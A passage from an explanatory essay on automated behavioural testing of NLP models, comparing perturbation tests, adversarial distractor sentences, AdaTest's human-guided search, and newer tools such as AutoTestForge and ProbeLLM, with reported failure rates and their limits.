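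None of these experiments tested fully automatic augmentation like GPT3Mix. People wrote the templates, labelled the Polyjuice pairs and directed GPT-3 at faults they had already found. Ribeiro and Lundberg argue that fully automatic augmentation can't add requirements missing from the existing data or repair faults in text very unlike it. They did not test this, but it is plausible because the reviews GPT3Mix generates closely follow the ones in its prompt. Unguided examples might fix fewer faults than templates but also break fewer topics, because they would be spread over the whole task instead of repeating one pattern.

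## Why do these methods find only certain kinds of problem?

Ribeiro and Lundberg called automated methods "severely restricted" but gave only one example and little argument. The restrictions come from how the tests work. Some are hard to avoid, while others matter less than they first appear to.

### Wrong before and after the change

While using AdaTest, Ribeiro and Lundberg found that Microsoft's commercial sentiment service labelled "I am a racial minority" as negative. The sentence states a fact about the speaker without complaining about anything, so the label is wrong.

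Suppose a tester runs an invariance test on this sentence. A program misspells "minority" as "minorty", and the service labels the new version negative too. The outputs match, so the test passes. It would also pass with an added full stop or a close paraphrase, provided that the service kept giving the same wrong label. AdaTest caught the fault because its test had a different expectation:

*f("I am a racial minority") ≠ negative*

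A person writing this only has to rule out one label, without deciding whether the sentence is neutral or positive, but a typo generator can't rule out even one label.

Invariance tests are least useful when a model is almost always wrong. Take a task with two labels, and suppose that a model misjudges a share *e* of some kind of sentence, with independent errors on the original and altered versions. The two outputs then differ with probability

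*2e(1 − e)*

If a model's errors on a sentence and its altered copy were independent, a model that is wrong 5% of the time and one that is wrong 95% of the time would both fail 9.5% of the tests, and a model that is always wrong would fail none. Real failure rates would probably be even lower, because a model that misjudges a sentence will often misjudge a near copy of it. The commercial services that misjudged at least 98.4% of sentences with a distant negation could have passed nearly every typo test on those sentences.

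One rule that Cho and colleagues tested comes close to this extreme. The task was to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. The rule joins two premises that each imply the same hypothesis and expects the answer to stay the same. Only 2% of about 3,000 tests failed, although the models had answered the seed input wrongly in about 28% of them. The rule therefore flagged roughly one wrong answer in 14.

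Scoring the outputs against reference answers solves this problem. *Brittlebench* did this with its misspelt exam questions, so a model that got both versions of a question wrong earned no credit for consistency. But this method requires labels, and a tester who has labels can find such errors without adding typos.

A larger change to a sentence can sometimes reveal a failure without labels. If a program replaces "a racial minority" with "an accountant" in a neutral sentence, the sentence should stay neutral, so a service that rates only the original as negative fails the test. Garg and colleagues used swaps like this to show that a toxicity model treated "gay" and "straight" differently. But someone has to think of the right swap. The CheckList tests on sensitive subjects had found no failures of this type in the commercial services.

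### Changes with a known effect

The easiest changes to automate are those that should not affect the right answer. These changes are good at finding oversensitivity to harmless rewording but poor at finding overstability, where the output stays the same although the meaning has changed. For example, a sentiment model that ignores the word "not" is overstable, but adding harmless typos to its inputs will not reveal this.

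Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, designed a test for overstability. They used systems that answer a question by picking out a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. Their method adds a misleading sentence to the end of the paragraph in four steps:

1. A program changes the meaning of the question by replacing words with opposites and names or numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
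2. It chooses a fake answer of the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
3. About 50 handwritten rules turn the new question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowd workers correct the grammar, and three others remove any sentence that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer.

The program tries the remaining sentences on the target model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. Jia and Liang scored answers by F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with the reference answer's. The average F1 across 16 systems fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. It fell to about 47% when the program added one of the approved sentences at random, without testing them on the model. People's scores on the random version fell only from 92.6% to 89.2%, so the sentences rarely misled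 human readers.

Jia and Liang's method adds a sentence to the passage without changing the right answer, so a test in which the answer should not change can still expose overstability. The added sentence shares many words with the question but has a different meaning, and a system that only matches words takes its answer from that sentence. A synonym or a typo doesn't add misleading text of this kind. But the method needed handwritten rules, a fake answer for each of 26 answer types and up to eight crowd workers per sentence. Jia and Liang also tried a fully automatic version, which searched for any ten words that made the system answer wrongly. It lowered the average score of four systems to 6.7%, but the added words were gibberish.

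Those systems are old, and newer models seem to cope well with irrelevant text. When Cho and colleagues added a random sentence to the input of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, 11% of tests failed, compared with 10% when the input did not change, though the two figures cover slightly different tasks. A random sentence is also much easier to ignore than one designed to look like the answer.

Directional expectations can find overstability with less effort. Cho and colleagues tested two such rules on relation extraction, where a model names the relationship between two people, places or things in a text. Both rules swap the two, and the answer should stay the same if the relationship is symmetrical, like "sibling of". The model failed 6% of these tests. If the relationship is asymmetrical, like "parent of", the answer should be reversed, and the model failed 80% of the tests. A model that ignored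 the order would fail every asymmetrical test but pass every symmetrical one.

The exact rates are uncertain because another breakdown in the same paper implies 49% and 95%. The asymmetrical rule fails far more often in both breakdowns, and Cho and colleagues list it among the rules that find many failures with few false alarms.

Rules that expect the answer to change are harder to write reliably than rules that expect it to stay the same. Replacing an adjective with its opposite may not change the answer if the question is about something else. Free-form answers are also hard to compare. Cho and colleagues treated two answers as equivalent if their similarity score was above 0.8 and as different if it was below 0.4, so a pair scoring 0.6 would fail whichever result the rule expected.

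### Changes that nobody thought of

One software team, whose model looked for tasks in emails, had checked that changing a person's name made no difference, but had not tried replacing the name with a pronoun. AdaTest revealed that the model treated "Karen will implement the feature" and "I will implement the feature" differently. A program could easily have made this swap in thousands of sentences, but nobody had put it on the list of changes to test.

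Handwritten patterns have the same limitation. In the CheckList study of 2020, Microsoft's sentiment service failed only 4% of a set of tests that included clearly positive sentences. People using AdaTest later found that the service labelled "I really liked this place" positive but "I really like this place" neutral. The earlier tests had covered this kind of sentence but hadn't included the variation that caused the error.

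Using a longer list of changes should help, and researchers have already published many. Cho and colleagues collected 191 rules covering 24 tasks, but the rules are less varied than their number suggests. One replaces words with synonyms, another replaces only nouns with synonyms, and a third replaces only words in the premise of an entailment question. Of the 32 rules for sentiment, 20 come from a single paper. The collection also leaves out papers that test only for fairness or bias, so a tester would need other sources for those tests.

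Programs can find some changes automatically. In the 2018 experiments on paraphrases, the program used translations to derive the rule of replacing "What" with "Which", without anyone suggesting it. This lets testers cover a wider range of wording, although the changes must still preserve the meaning. Searching for the most damaging change doesn't remove the limitation either, because the search covers only the changes available to the program.

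### Tests that stay close to their seed inputs

A program can make 36,000 tests by applying each of 36 kinds of change once to each of 1,000 seed inputs. Every test is a slight variation on a seed input, so the tests, like GPT-3's generated reviews, will rarely contain a construction that the seed inputs lack.

For invariance tests, gaps in the seed inputs are easier to fix than the other restrictions, because the inputs need no labels and a company can keep adding recent text from its users. The problem remains for new products without users and for rare requests that nobody has made yet.

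A program could also apply several changes in succession to produce an input further from the original, but each change adds to the risk of altering the right answer. If each change has a 90% chance of leaving the right answer intact, five changes together have only about a 59% chance (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

People who try to fool a model tend to make larger edits than these programs do. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, examined whether training on small edits prepares a model for human attempts. They used a dataset in which people had written entailment examples to fool a series of models over three rounds. The researchers trained BERT on the human examples from the first round, then added different kinds of synthetic examples based on them. Its accuracy on each round was:

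| Training examples | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| With word substitutions from TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| With word substitutions from BERT-Attack | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| With direct imitations of human examples | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| With imitations steered towards the right label | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

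TextFooler and BERT-Attack replace the words that most affect a prediction. Training on the examples they generate lowered accuracy in the first two rounds and raised it slightly in the third. Examples from a language model trained to imitate the human examples helped in every round.

Yet among correctly labelled examples, 98% of TextFooler's fooled the model trained on the first round, compared with 67% of the human examples from the second round. A program can therefore produce many examples that fool a model, but training on them may not prepare the model for the ones people find.

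Incorrect labels alone can't explain TextFooler's poor results. The researchers judged 51% of its labels correct in a sample of 100, but only 39% of the labels on the direct imitations, which were much more useful. The experiment measures how useful examples are for training, which is only indirect evidence about how well they work as tests, since a word substitution could expose a genuine fault and still be a poor training example.

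The imitations also stayed close to their sources. The steered method mostly recombined phrases from the about 17,000 human examples. Sinha and colleagues found little or no benefit with 500 human examples or fewer. The imitation methods' better results seem to have depended on learning from good seed inputs.

### Generated text without a specification

Unguided data augmentation can produce completely new sentences, so it depends less on the wording of individual seed inputs. But it has no specification of what the target model should do beyond what the existing examples show.

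Suppose a company wants its sentiment model to treat statements about identity as neutral, but its data contains no such statements. A generator might happen to write one, but it would have to guess the label, because the label depends on a company decision that the generator can't infer from examples about other subjects. Ribeiro and Lundberg's argument that automatic augmentation can't add missing requirements is convincing in this case.

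Generators also make mistakes that a tester can confuse with failures of the target model. In one AdaTest session, GPT-3 proposed a test that required the target model not to label "I am tired of being silenced" as negative. The user rejected the test because the sentence is plainly a complaint. Without that check, a target model that correctly answered "negative" would have failed.

An unguided generator also doesn't follow up on promising results. If the target model misjudges 2% of generated reviews, 1,000 reviews will contain about 20 failures, possibly with several causes. One failure that involves an unusual comparison could be a fluke or the first sign of a serious weakness. A tester needs more examples of that kind to find out which, but an unguided program continues to generate reviews as before.

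These objections are weaker if the generator has learned from much more varied text than the seed inputs contain. GPT-3's graded labels, for example, taught smaller models things they had not learned from their own training data. Unguided generation can also estimate how often the target model fails on text like the generated examples. If the labels are reliable, the estimate is the share of examples that the model gets wrong. A search that keeps returning to difficult examples would overstate this rate, because it collects too many failures.

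### What a narrow test is good for

Narrow tests are quick to run and easy to repeat. According to *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the tool that Cho and colleagues used, testing one seed input takes two or three calls to the target model and little time beyond that. The researchers ran the same set of about 178,000 tests on each of three models, so they could compare the models on equally hard tests.

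A company can rerun the same tests whenever it updates a model. If failures from swapped names rise from 3% to 8%, the developers know to investigate how the new version handles names. An open-ended search might find more interesting faults, but it would be less useful for this comparison because each run tries different inputs.

In the hand-checked sample, the share of false alarms from these automated tests ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the rule and the task. A developer therefore has to check a sample of each rule's results before relying on them, but can reuse the best rules afterwards.

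### A person and a language model search together

AdaTest addresses several of the restrictions by having a language model write tests, guided by a person and the target model's results. The user starts with a few tests on a topic, such as sentences that negate something positive. The program puts about seven of them in a prompt, usually with the ones closest to failing near the end, where they have the most influence. GPT-3 then writes 25 to 150 new tests.

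The program runs the new tests on the target model and sorts them by how badly they fail. The user reads only the top few, accepts the valid ones and can group them into narrower topics. The accepted tests go into the next prompt. In one session, the first accepted suggestion was "This is not good", and the target model's confidence that it was positive was 0. The next three criticised particular dishes, and the model's confidence that they were positive rose from 0.28 to 0.6 and then to 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

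The search began with a sentence that the model judged correctly and ended with one that it clearly misjudged. A person could have written that last sentence, but would have had no particular reason to try it.

To measure the benefit, Ribeiro and Lundberg had ten people with a background in machine learning and NLP test Microsoft's sentiment service and GPT-2, an older language model, which completed sentences. Each person worked on eight tasks of up to eight minutes, half with AdaTest and half with CheckList. The participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, after the researchers removed invalid tests and near-duplicates.

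In a second study, 24 people without technical training looked for harmless political statements that an online moderation service would label toxic. They spent five minutes with a tool similar to Dynabench, a platform on which people write examples to fool a model, and then ten minutes with AdaTest. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest, but everyone used it second, so practice may explain some of the gain. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice accounts for at most a factor of 2.5, which would still leave AdaTest with a fourfold advantage.

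Neither study compared AdaTest with a perturbation program or unguided augmentation. CheckList can perturb text, but its users still had to decide what to test. The studies therefore show that AdaTest uses people's time better than other tools that depend on people. They do not measure how restricted fully automated methods are, so the 2022 judgement that those methods are restricted rests mainly on argument.

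Failures per minute would also be a poor measure for that comparison, because a typo generator running unattended can report thousands of failures that might all have the same cause. A better measure would be the number of different kinds of real failure that each method finds for the same amount of human work.

In a smaller trial, a bilingual speaker without technical training looked for mistakes of grammatical gender in English-to-Portuguese translations, such as a masculine word for a female doctor. In 20 minutes split between working with AdaTest and without it, the speaker found 32 failures with it and four without. The failures found with AdaTest involved 30 different subjects and 27 predicates, while all the sentences written by hand used only 15 subjects and 11 predicates. This suggests that AdaTest widened the search as well as speeding it up, but the result comes from only one person.

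A person who guides a search can miss things, just as the author of a list of changes can, so the results also depend on who provides the guidance. In the study of political statements, half the participants were progressive and half conservative, and each wrote statements both from their own perspective and on behalf of the other side. Other people judged the statements appropriate twice as often when the participants wrote from their own perspective.

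### Automated test writing with AutoTestForge

Language models can now write the patterns that CheckList's users had to write by hand. *AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for sentiment analysis and for deciding whether two texts mean the same thing. A language model writes labelled sentence patterns, and a program fills in their slots. The system then replaces words with related ones, inserts details about religion or nationality, adds spelling errors and searches for changes that fool the model being tested.

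The researchers compared the result with ordinary test data, CheckList and TestAug, an earlier tool that writes tests with GPT-3. The average failure rates over four small classifiers per task were:

| Source of tests | Sentiment | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test data | 8.9% | 23.1% |
| CheckList | 16.0% | 17.8% |
| TestAug | 17.8% | 15.9% |
| AutoTestForge | 30.9% | 34.6% |

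These figures exaggerate how many more faults a broad automated system finds, because of the way AutoTestForge selects its tests. Five models vote on each test, and the system discards those that all five answer as expected. Suppose a target model fails 100 out of 1,000 tests, a failure rate of 10%. If the system discards 600 tests that the target model passes, the same 100 failures are now out of 400 tests, and the rate rises to 25%.

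Two of the four classifiers tested in each task were also among the five voters. The filter removes only tests that these two passed, so their failure rates can only go up. The final filter also keeps tests on which most of the voters disagree with the expected answer, and some of those expected answers may be wrong.

The extra changes also made the text worse. An automatic classifier rated 0.7% of the original machine-written sentiment tests as low quality, compared with 31.9% after AutoTestForge expanded them. Xing and colleagues regard this as a natural result of testing unusual input, but it makes some of the failures less relevant to ordinary users.

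They also tested four larger language models, including GPT-4o. For sentiment, the failure rate was 35.3% on tests based on human-written patterns and 20.5% on tests based on entirely machine-written ones. The researchers suggest that language models tend to write text that other language models handle well. If so, a fully automatic system could miss some of the weaknesses it shares with the model it tests. The evidence is mixed, though, because human-written patterns showed no such advantage in the comparison of meaning.

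AutoTestForge combines perturbation with machine-written tests, and the tools it is compared with also rely on human-written patterns or generated text. The comparison doesn't include a simple perturbation program or an unguided generator by itself, so it can't show how much each of those methods misses.

### Automated search guided by failures

Recent systems can also follow up failures without a person choosing each step. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from existing benchmarks and uses a language model to write new questions. It divides these between unfamiliar topics and variations on questions that have already produced failures. It can search the web or run calculations to find the right answer, then groups the failures and describes what each group has in common.

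The researchers compared these groups with the groups of failures from ordinary benchmarks. The number of failures below is the number of groups multiplied by their average size:

| Target model | Groups from benchmarks | Failures in them | Groups from ProbeLLM | Failures in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 121 | 10 | 108 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 4 | 241 | 19 | 239 |
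| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 228 | 11 | 149 |
| Ministral, 14 billion parameters | 6 | 150 | 18 | 191 |

ProbeLLM produced more groups even when it contributed fewer failures, so the number of failures doesn't fully explain the difference. This is better evidence of a wider range of weaknesses than a high failure rate would be. But ProbeLLM groups failures using descriptions of both the question and the error, and it is designed to search for new topics, so some of the additional groups may be the same weakness in different subjects. It also left 32% to 51% of the failures ungrouped, depending on the model.

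In the closest thing to a direct comparison with perturbation, Huang, Jiang and colleagues report that questions created with the help of tools exposed failures more effectively than perturbed questions within the same system. But questions that require a calculation or a web search may simply be harder, so the result doesn't show that they reveal more kinds of weakness.

ProbeLLM still uses perturbation when it explores the area around a failure. It may replace a person or an attribute in a question, but it checks the answer to the new question instead of assuming the old one still holds. This lets it find models that get both questions wrong, as well as models that overlook a change in meaning. Each test cost less than $0.10 on average, which is low for a generated question with a checked answer but more than the cost of adding a typo.

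The system works only on questions whose answers it can verify. A web search can show when a battle took place, but not whether a company should treat "I am a racial minority" as a negative statement. Someone still has to state what the model should do in cases like that.
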